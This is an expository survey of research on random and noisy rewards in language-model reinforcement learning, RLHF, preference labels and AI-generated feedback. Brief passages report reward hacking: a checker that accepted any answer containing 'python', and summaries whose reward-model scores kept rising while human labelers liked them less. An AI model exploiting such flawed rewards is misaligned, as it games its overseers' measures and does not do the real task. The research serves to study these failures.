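Wandering can improve the average score if the model has more to gain than to lose. Suppose one push would raise accuracy by 40 points and the opposite push would lower it by 10. Each is equally likely, so the average gain is 15 points. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give a general version of this argument. For any smooth measure of behavior, the average change after one small step is approximately

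(η²/2) · tr(H·C)

Here η is the step size, C describes how far the random pushes spread in each direction, H describes how the measure curves in those directions, and tr adds up their combined effects. The result can be positive or negative, so improvement is possible but not guaranteed. The formula is only a guide because accuracy isn't a smooth measure. Both H and C depend on the pretrained model, so the prior can affect the outcome.

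If most of a model's answers are already right, random rewards will mostly reward right answers, but they will mostly penalize right answers too. The model's existing accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

The probability of a random reward doesn't have to be 50%. Shao and colleagues got gains of 15 to 20 points with probabilities from 0.7 down to 0.001, although the speed of learning varied. At 0.001, about 98% of groups of 16 answers contain no reward and cause no update. At a probability of zero, the model didn't change.

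### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bias in GRPO. The algorithm uses a rule called clipping to limit how far one batch of answers can move the model. In a rewarded answer, the incentive to raise a token's probability disappears once the probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and in a penalized answer, the incentive to lower it disappears at 0.8 times.

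With random rewards, clipping pulls a token's probability back towards its old value, because only downward corrections count above the upper limit and only upward ones count below the lower limit. But a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that likely tokens get the upward corrections without the downward ones. Clipping should therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

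Qwen often writes a Python program and then predicts its output without running it. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. With random rewards, this share rose as high as 95.6%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. If these two success rates had stayed the same, the extra code alone would have added about 10 points to accuracy, nearly half of the gain.

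A prompt can have much of the same effect without any training. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so strengthening a habit helps only if the habit is good. A blog post from the same project, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4% improvement for Qwen from an irrelevant prompt.

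The evidence that clipping causes the change is weaker. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways and got no reliable improvement, but some unclipped runs with other random seeds succeeded. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found that Qwen often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

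That ratio doesn't settle whether clipping causes the gains, because the large part averages out to zero under random rewards, while a small bias in one direction adds up. The successful unclipped runs are better evidence. Mao and colleagues also saw gains in 55 runs in which no token's probability went past the clipping limits. So clipping may contribute to some of the gains, but models can improve without it.

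Clipping does seem to make training more stable. Without it, the score of a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed as the model's updates grew out of control. Qwen's answers became less varied with clipping and more varied without it. Accuracy could rise in both cases, so growing confidence can't be the general explanation either.

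### Memorized test answers

A simpler possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word on 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

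This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500 problems, which is known as contamination. It doesn't prove that random rewards worked by bringing out memorized answers. To test that, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, each a random expression with five or ten steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems and weaker ones on the ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

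A weakness of the comparison is that the correct reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right number, because exact answers were rare, while the random reward was still a coin toss. The comparison shows that correct feedback was valuable on these problems. It is weaker evidence about why coin tosses had worked on MATH-500, because both the training problems and the test were different.

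Part of the MATH-500 gain may also come from a low starting score. Qwen did much worse when the prompt used its official chat format, which the base model hadn't learned to handle. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training only raised the model to the score it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a model trained for better reasoning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

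In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. For Llama, both rose. They then copied internal activity from the trained Qwen into the original model and traced the recovered answers to the middle layers. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered performance on the contaminated tests.

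These interventions show that the neurons affect the score, but the link to memory depends partly on an assumption. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem that the model solved by switching to code would also count. Qwen gained slightly on LiveMathBench too, and its answers to the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that better formatting or existing ability explains this gain.

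Contamination also isn't enough to produce a large gain. Chen and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen maths model, which may also have been contaminated, improved much less than the 7B model. Shao and colleagues did see the smaller model improve, but more slowly. The Llama model taught by a stronger one improved about as much as Qwen, but this doesn't rule out contamination, because both the original Llama and its teacher showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500. The gains Mao and colleagues found on newly generated word problems are harder to explain by memorized answers.

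### Do stronger models lose less?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to models that are already good at a task. Suppose c of the G answers in a group are right. With correct rewards, the right answers together get an above-average reward of

c · (G − c) / G

before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Random rewards sometimes reward a wrong answer or fail to reward a right one, and the formula also gives the average amount lost through these mistakes. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when fourteen are right. The loss also varies less from group to group for the stronger model, which matches Chen and colleagues' observation that training is smoother when accuracy starts near 70% than when it starts near 50%.

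Their other experiments are consistent with this. When they trained models on harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving much, but two stronger models improved. Whether a model improves apparently depends on how strong it is relative to the difficulty of the problems.

The formula explains why strong models suffer less, but it doesn't explain why they improve. The average loss equals the whole advantage that the right answers would have had with correct rewards. Random rewards destroy all of the useful signal on average, and a strong model loses less only because it had less signal to begin with. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with two right answers out of 16 loses 1.75, the same as one with 14, yet weak models tend not to benefit.

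### The same coin tosses for two checkpoints

Mao and colleagues tested this explanation by giving identical answers and identical rewards to two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. The first checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, which covered 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web. The second came from 5 billion tokens into "mid-training", the next stage, which used a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text.

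Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to maths word problems. Mao and colleagues assigned rewards by coin toss and then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs per combination:

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
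| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

When both checkpoints were trained on the mid-training checkpoint's answers, the mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both had learned from the same number of wrongly rewarded answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference, and something about the mid-training checkpoint must have made it respond better to the same training. The answers also mattered, because both checkpoints gained more from the mid-training checkpoint's answers.

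This result shows that Chen and colleagues' account of models that learn from their own answers is incomplete, but doesn't refute it. The account leaves out what Mao and colleagues call "reachability", the performance a model can reach through further training with a given procedure, budget and source of information. Two checkpoints can have the same score but different reachability. OLMo-2 scored 3.5% on the word problems after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining. With correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one.

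### No information about the right answers

Random rewards are useful for measuring what a model already has because they contain no information about the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove this for training in which each reward is a coin toss independent of the question, the answer and everything that came before, and in which no other part of the procedure uses the answer key. Under these conditions, replacing the answer key with any other key doesn't change the probability of any possible training run.

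In the proof, two runs have different answer keys but the same random draws. Both start with the same weights and question, so they produce the same answer. The coin lands the same way in both, so they make the same update. They therefore begin the next step with identical weights, and the same argument applies to every step until training ends.

A researcher who uses the answer key to choose among finished runs still adds information about the correct answers. Choosing one of eight runs adds at most three bits, but even one bit is enough to pick an excellent model over a terrible one. The theorem also doesn't cover the exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs that Mao and colleagues did before choosing their training settings. The average over all runs is therefore better evidence than the best run.

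### Random words in the prompt

A model can also learn from the prompt. Mao and colleagues used random rewards to train a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, and replaced the maths questions with random tokens. In one version, they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, they randomised the whole prompt. They then tested the model on real word problems.

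| Training prompt | Runs | Average final score | Best | Gained over 10 points | Fell to 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real maths questions | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction with random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

The checkpoint scored 20.5% before training. With the instruction, one run reached 68.5% even though the model never saw a maths question in training. Without the instruction, the scores barely moved, although training still changed the weights. The instruction apparently led the model to write answers in the style of a maths solution, and random rewards could then strengthen or weaken that behavior.

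The average score with the instruction was still lower than the starting score. The instruction made large gains and large losses possible, and more runs collapsed than improved by over 10 points. The average was even lower with real maths questions. Reporting only the best runs would make random rewards look like a good way to train this checkpoint, when they usually weren't.

Clay and colleagues found a similar dependence on prompts. According to Mao and colleagues' account of the work, random rewards improved a Qwen maths model when the training prompts were about mathematics, but when the prompts came from general conversations, the rewards had little effect on one maths test and lowered the score on another.

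### How the effect of feedback changes during pretraining

Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment at 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints. They generated 1,000 math word problems from templates, used 800 for training and held out 200 for testing. From each checkpoint, they did four training runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones. The table gives the average final scores for four checkpoints, calculated from the individual runs.

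| Checkpoint | Before reinforcement learning | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | −0.1 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 75.2 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 59.1 |
| End of mid-training | 20.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% | 85.6 |

Early in pretraining, a stage Mao and colleagues call "dormant", neither correct nor random rewards helped much. Correct rewards added 0.4 points, presumably because the model almost never produced a right answer to reward. By the end of pretraining, a stage they call "receptive", correct rewards added 79.5 points, while random ones added only 4.3. The model's score before reinforcement learning rose by two points between these stages, so nearly all of the change was in how well it could use feedback.

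The paper calls the last stage "autodidactic", or self-taught. At the checkpoint five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards raised scores by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs. Four of those runs accounted for the gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four ended below 18%. Across all twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Over all 96 mid-training runs, the average score rose from 18.5% to about 22%, but more than half of the runs ended below where they started.

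A better prior therefore made correct feedback far more effective before it could replace even part of that feedback. With more pretraining, correct rewards went from useless to highly effective, while random rewards remained weak. Later, the prior could sometimes produce a large gain even when the reward carried no information, but correct rewards were still much better and far more reliable. In mid-training, correct rewards brought 45 of 48 runs above 90%, while random rewards brought none.

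Random rewards are unreliable, which may also explain why Wu and colleagues saw so little effect on new arithmetic problems. Only 15 of the 96 mid-training runs ended at 50% or higher, so an experiment with a few runs could easily miss the effect.

Much of the improvement may be in how the model presents its answers. The main scoring method accepted a correct number almost anywhere in the response. When Mao and colleagues also required the answer on a separate marked line, as specified in the prompt, all 15 of those successful runs fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. Some low starting scores were misleading too. A checkpoint of a newer model, OLMo-3, scored 15.5% partly because it often answered the question and then made up another one, and the scoring program could take a number from the second question. Counting only the first part of each response raised its score to 53%. Random rewards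 could therefore raise a score by making a model stop after it answers, without improving its arithmetic.

Mid-training also included problems similar to those on the test, so the later checkpoints had more practice with such problems as well as more general ability. The runs with correct and random rewards differed in one other training setting, so the gap between them is a slightly imperfect measure of what correct feedback adds.

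When rewards start to help depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised OLMo-2 to 97.5% on questions about invented people and cities, whose prompts contain all the necessary facts, but to no more than 8.5% on the word problems. On programming problems, correct rewards didn't work reliably until mid-training. SmolLM2, a smaller model, responded to correct rewards only at the last of four checkpoints and never gained much from random ones. So the same model can need good feedback on one task, be unable to use it on another, and occasionally improve without it on a third.

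### From answer checkers to human judges

These experiments used no human judgments, but a developer could apply the same control to human feedback by repeating the training with randomly assigned preferences. Each version would need several runs, since a single random-reward run from the best OLMo-2 checkpoint could have ended anywhere from 2.5% to 77.5%. The test would also need more than one kind of base model, because Shao and colleagues warn in the revised version of their paper that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

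Human judges make mistakes, and research on faulty answer checkers offers some guidance on how much this matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors weaken the useful signal, as in the earlier example of flipped labels, but some models tolerate many of them. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30%.

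Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse than random ones. In another study, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Annotators' occasional carelessness is probably closer to random error, while a shared preference for confident or lengthy answers is closer to an error a model can exploit.

In RLHF, people's choices train a reward model, which then scores the answers of the model in training. If those choices were coin tosses, the reward model would fit some of the noise in them and then give the same answer the same score every time. The model in training could learn to produce answers with high but arbitrary scores, which it couldn't do if each reward were a fresh coin toss. Random preferences in RLHF might therefore do more harm than random rewards did in these experiments, but the results from answer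 checkers don't show how much more.

The largest difference between maths and human preferences is in what the prior can contain. A model with enough skill can work out the answer to a maths question from the question alone, and even training on random rewards may bring that skill out. But a request for advice or a short story doesn't determine which response a particular group of people will prefer. Random rewards might still make a model's responses tidier or more fluent, which people might prefer. The theorem still applies, with the group's preferences in place of the answer key, so random rewards would be just as likely to produce the same model if another group wanted the opposite.

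## How much of a chat assistant's behaviour needs preference training?

The main ways to turn a base model into a chat assistant are to write a prompt that shows how an assistant talks, train the model to imitate demonstrations, or train it on preference comparisons. Early papers on RLHF for language models compared these methods, which gives a rough idea of what each adds. But their main comparisons didn't include a version trained on random preferences, so they measure the value of a whole training stage, including its extra computing time.

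### Prompts, demonstrations and preferences

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Their weakest baseline was a pretrained model with examples of good summaries in its prompt, which they call "zero-shot" despite the examples. The next weakest was trained on about 123,000 posts with summaries by the original posters. The RLHF models started from that second baseline and learned from almost 65,000 comparisons by paid labelers.

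Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-weight RLHF model to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. On news articles, which neither kind of model had trained on, the RLHF models also clearly beat the supervised models and those that were only pretrained.

The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion weights, length explains about a third of their advantage over supervised training. RLHF also used more paid human work. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have labelers spend as long writing demonstrations. The supervised models instead imitated summaries from Reddit, which were free. Labelers gave the top score to 23% of the Reddit summaries, 20% of the 6.7-billion-weight supervised model's summaries and 45% of the RLHF model's. Better demonstrations might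 have closed some of the gap between the two models.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared all the stages on requests from OpenAI's customers. Labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, then GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, and InstructGPT highest. The table shows how often they preferred the largest InstructGPT to other models of the same size in direct comparisons. The last column converts each percentage into a lead on the Bradley-Terry scale.

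| InstructGPT compared with | Preferred InstructGPT | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 with a prompt | 71% | 0.90 |
| GPT-3 trained on demonstrations | 73% | 1.02 |

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, these leads can be subtracted from each other. On that assumption, the prompt closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and the demonstrations closed about two fifths. That puts the prompt slightly ahead of the demonstrations, contrary to the overall ranking, but the margins of error are wide enough to explain the conflict. Either way, at least half of the improvement came only with preference training.

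This may be an underestimate, because both baselines were chosen partly using preferences. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team kept the prompt whose answers the reward model scored highest. The team also used reward-model scores to choose the final version of the supervised model.

The kind of demonstration mattered more than the number. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections were mostly tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

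*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) tested how much a prompt alone could improve a model's behaviour. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt, which consisted of 14 imaginary conversations between a person and an assistant, totalling 4,600 words, and they did not tune it for any test. The prompt made models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses, and larger models benefited more. The assistant never refused a dangerous request in the conversations, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. They had presumably learned from their pretraining text how a polite and careful assistant behaves, so the prompt only had to indicate that they should behave like one.

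Askell and colleagues still expected prompts to have serious limits. A model that imitates an honest character may imply that it can book a flight, because the character could. Somebody has to tell the model what it can really do, because text written before the model existed can't contain that information.

Since prompts help larger models more, the GPT-3 results may understate what a prompt can do for a current base model. But prompts can include human feedback indirectly. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) used the base version of Llama 2 as a chat assistant by adding relevant examples to each prompt. The answers in those examples came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

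### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The success of such methods led to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for it. Zhou and colleagues, who stated the hypothesis in 2023, produced LIMA, a strong instruction-following model, by training a base model on just 1,000 examples. Lin and colleagues then developed URIAL, which gets a base model to follow instructions without changing its weights, using a carefully designed prompt that explains the task and gives a few examples.

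Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on many tasks kept improving with training well beyond a few examples. They saw this as evidence against the view that pretraining already supplies the knowledge, because a few examples should then bring a model close to its best performance.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. They took base Llama 2 models and altered only the last layer, which turns a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The earlier layers, which process the question, stayed the same. They trained the new layer to imitate the official chat version of Llama 2. These are the results for the 13-billion-weight model:

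| Version | Maths problems solved | Toxicity score | Harmful answers | Truthful, informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| URIAL prompt | 17.7% | 0.00 | 5% | 50% |
| LIMA training | 11.4% | 0.91 | 82% | 51% |
| New last layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| Official chat model | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

The new layer eliminated toxic and harmful answers, but across the 7- and 13-billion-weight models it recovered only 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness.

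One maths problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts, two dozen cupcakes and six dozen cheesecakes at different prices per dozen. The base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new last layer, it correctly worked out the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. A change of style was enough to make the model work step by step, which helped, but it still made arithmetic mistakes.

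LIMA training barely changed how often the larger model gave harmful answers, but it raised the smaller model's rate from 66% to 84%. LIMA's examples presumably taught the model to do what people ask, even when the request is harmful. A base model can imitate an obliging assistant or a cautious one, and the developer has to decide which one they want.

That decision didn't come from the new last layer either, since the layer learned from a chat model whose developers had already used human feedback. Chen and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that much of what training adds can fit in a shallow part of the model, but not that developers could have found the right change without feedback.

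### Measuring what the base model lacks

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the dispute has dragged on because nobody had defined "superficial" precisely. They see no reason to limit the term to changes in the last layer, and propose to measure how much information a model needs in order to do a task. For a task T, a target performance d and a given model, the task complexity is

C(T at d | model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T with the model's help

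The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried programs that contain a prompt, training examples with the code to train on them, or changes to the weights. They compressed the contents and counted the bits. Prompts gave the best results for very short programs, training examples for medium ones and weight changes for the longest.

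Very little information was often enough to raise base models' scores substantially. Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, the model reached 78.4%.

Reaching a base model's best performance can take far more. The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for its best maths score and about 3 megabytes for its best score on following instructions. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed about 6.2 gigabytes for maths, roughly the size of the model. This fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding, since the last few points of performance can take much more to gain than the first.

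After the developers' own post-training, the same models did better and needed much less help, and making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. This may be partly because the post-training data included training examples for these two tests. Post-training also combines several methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preferences. The main experiments tested maths, translation and instructions that a program can check, none of which measures what people like.

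A short program can still be very hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the length of the finished program, not the data or computing time used to find it. Similarly, the combination to a safe may have only six digits, but someone who doesn't know it could need hundreds of thousands of tries.

Human preferences also carry little information and take a lot of work to collect. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues contain at most about 8 kilobytes. The rankings behind InstructGPT, with four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, contain at most 76 kilobytes. (These figures exclude the answers, most of which models wrote.) So even if a base model needs only a few kilobytes of human choices to become a good assistant, people may still have to spend thousands of hours making those choices.

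### How many comparisons are enough?

A better pretrained model can reduce the number of labels needed. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons improved a reward model's accuracy at predicting labelers' choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size improved it by about 1.8 points. Doubling the size helped about as much as tripling the number of comparisons, although size is only a rough measure of how good a prior is.

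Existing human feedback can also reduce the number of new labels needed. Askell and colleagues first trained their reward models on public data that reflects people's preferences, including Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. With this earlier training, large models learned more from the same 500 or 5,000 new comparisons. The votes on those sites are still human judgments, even though most voters didn't know they were helping to train an assistant.

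A fixed set of comparisons can improve a model only so far. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models lightly against an early reward model, the summaries improved. With much more training, the reward model's scores kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less and less, until the scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, avoided part of this problem by collecting comparisons during training. They used a Google DeepMind Gemma model with 9 billion weights that had already learned from demonstrations. The usual "offline" method collects all the comparisons using the starting model's answers, then trains on them. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, so each new comparison is between answers the current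 model would give.

The system also selects which answers to compare. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 variants of the reward model's final layers predict which answer in each pair would win. The system then requests a choice between the two answers for which those predictions differ most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

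With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the offline method with 200,000. Part of the improvement came from continuous updating, because a version that picked pairs at random also did much better than the offline method. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that random selection is a strong baseline in another form of online preference training, so the benefit of choosing pairs carefully may depend on the method.

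In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, a reward model made the choices instead of people, and it also judged the results. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Human choices may be less consistent, which could reduce the savings. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million choices would match a billion offline ones, but this prediction extends a fitted curve far beyond their data.

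Still, a tenfold saving means the number of labels in a typical RLHF project is a poor measure of how much information the model lacked. The model could probably have predicted many of those labels already.

### Training on wrong labels

None of these results shows how much of the improvement came from the content of people's choices. A control with random preferences would measure that, but researchers rarely run one. Many flip some of the labels, but usually far too few to make them random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for instance, defines the error rate as less than one half, which excludes purely random labels.

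Most of these studies use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best possible RLHF model, solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can compute scores from the model's own probabilities instead of using a reward model. It adjusts the model until these scores predict the recorded choices well.

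In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) raised the share of wrong preference labels from 5% to 50%, where the labels are random. They used T5-Large, a small model already trained on demonstrations of summaries or helpful dialogue. T5-Large wrote pairs of answers, and a larger model trained on human preferences labeled them and later judged the results.

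Even with 45% of the labels wrong, DPO produced a model that beat its starting version more than half the time. With random labels, the trained model lost more often than it won. So on these tasks, the prior and the training procedure couldn't improve the model without some information in the labels.

The preference labels didn't have to contain much signal. Flipping 45% of them leaves only a tenth of the average signal. As long as fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that crowd workers get 19% to 37% of such comparisons wrong, so ordinary human labels are mostly in the range where more errors lower the win rate only modestly.

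*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found an even smaller effect on a planning task. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, DPO's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 83.0% to 79.6%. The model trained on demonstrations alone won 47.7% of the time.

Random labels did harm here, while random rewards sometimes improved maths models. One possible reason is that DPO trained on a fixed set of labels, so mistaken labels were never offset by new random ones. The small summarization model may also have lacked useful behaviours for the training to strengthen.

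Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of labeling error did about equal harm, but none of the three consistently favored a particular type of answer. Errors that do favor one type are worse. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), DPO ranked 63.3% of answer pairs correctly with clean labels and 62.3% at the lowest rate of random label flipping. When the flips depended on the answers' length, it ranked only 51.7% correctly, barely better than chance.

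Changing human labels can even help. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of labels in a dialogue dataset that a model disagreed with. This raised DPO's win rate over the model trained on demonstrations from 51.0% to 55.7%, so the original human preferences had added almost nothing to the demonstrations. On Reddit summaries, flipping 20% of the labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

If both answers in a comparison are better than what the model would write, it can learn from either, regardless of the label. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the preferred answers matters much more than the quality of the rejected ones. It also argues that one common form of DPO is close to imitating the preferred answers. With answers from a stronger model, even random labels might therefore produce an improvement. The random-label test by Gao and colleagues largely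 avoids this problem because the model wrote both answers itself.

In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models to imitate people's answers to questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Each question had several answers, and the training gave more weight to those that people had voted for most. For the control, they shuffled the weights among the answers to each question, so the models saw the same text and the same set of weights. They ran this control ten times for each model on each dataset, or 40 times in total.

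They then measured how much more probable each model made the preferred answer than the rejected one on new questions. In all four settings, training on the real votes increased this gap more than training on any of the ten shuffled versions did. If the votes had carried no useful information, that would happen by chance about once in 14,600 tries. This is strong evidence that the models learned from the votes themselves. But the method was weighted imitation, not RLHF, and the test measured probabilities, so it doesn't show how much better people would find the models' own answers.

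Shuffled controls are still uncommon, though they need no new labels. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) includes one for training on 251,334 moral annotations.

Results from Yuan and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that more human-written text could replace preference labels. They trained a chat model on human answers and scored new answers by how much more probable the training had made them. These scores distinguished human answers from the chat model's almost perfectly. But they matched people's preferences only weakly in three datasets, and when the two answers were of similar length, the agreement fell to chance or below. People often want an assistant to write differently from how they write themselves, so a model can become much better at imitating people without producing answers they like any better.

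## Can a model's own judgements replace human labels?

A model may be able to recognize the answers people prefer even if it doesn't write them. It could then label preference comparisons itself, and developers would need far fewer annotators.

Bai and colleagues introduced an early version of this idea, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model judged which of two answers was less harmful, using about 16 written principles. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model's labels replaced human ones only for harmlessness, and people still labeled helpfulness. The people who write the principles also leave much unspecified, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the model's judgments may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or a mix of the two.

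*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces human preference labels with a language model's, on three text-generation tasks. People liked the resulting models about as much as models trained on human labels. A 2025 review, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, cites research suggesting that many of RLAIF's gains come from using a judge much stronger than the model being trained. That can't be the whole explanation, because *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also found gains when the judge was the same checkpoint that training started from.

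Developers now treat AI labels mainly as a cheap approximation of human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that AI labels carry over the biases and overconfidence of the model that produces them, and describes work on combining many AI labels with a few good human ones.

RLAIF is a poor test of the prior, though, because the judge model has often been trained on human feedback itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that preferences learned this way trace back to whatever did the labeling rather than to a sample of people. A better test would take the labels from a base model.

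### Finding labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method for replacing human labels with a model's own judgements. ICM starts with a base model and a list of unlabeled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It then searches for the set of true and false labels for which the model can best predict each label from the others.

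The first part of the score is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels)

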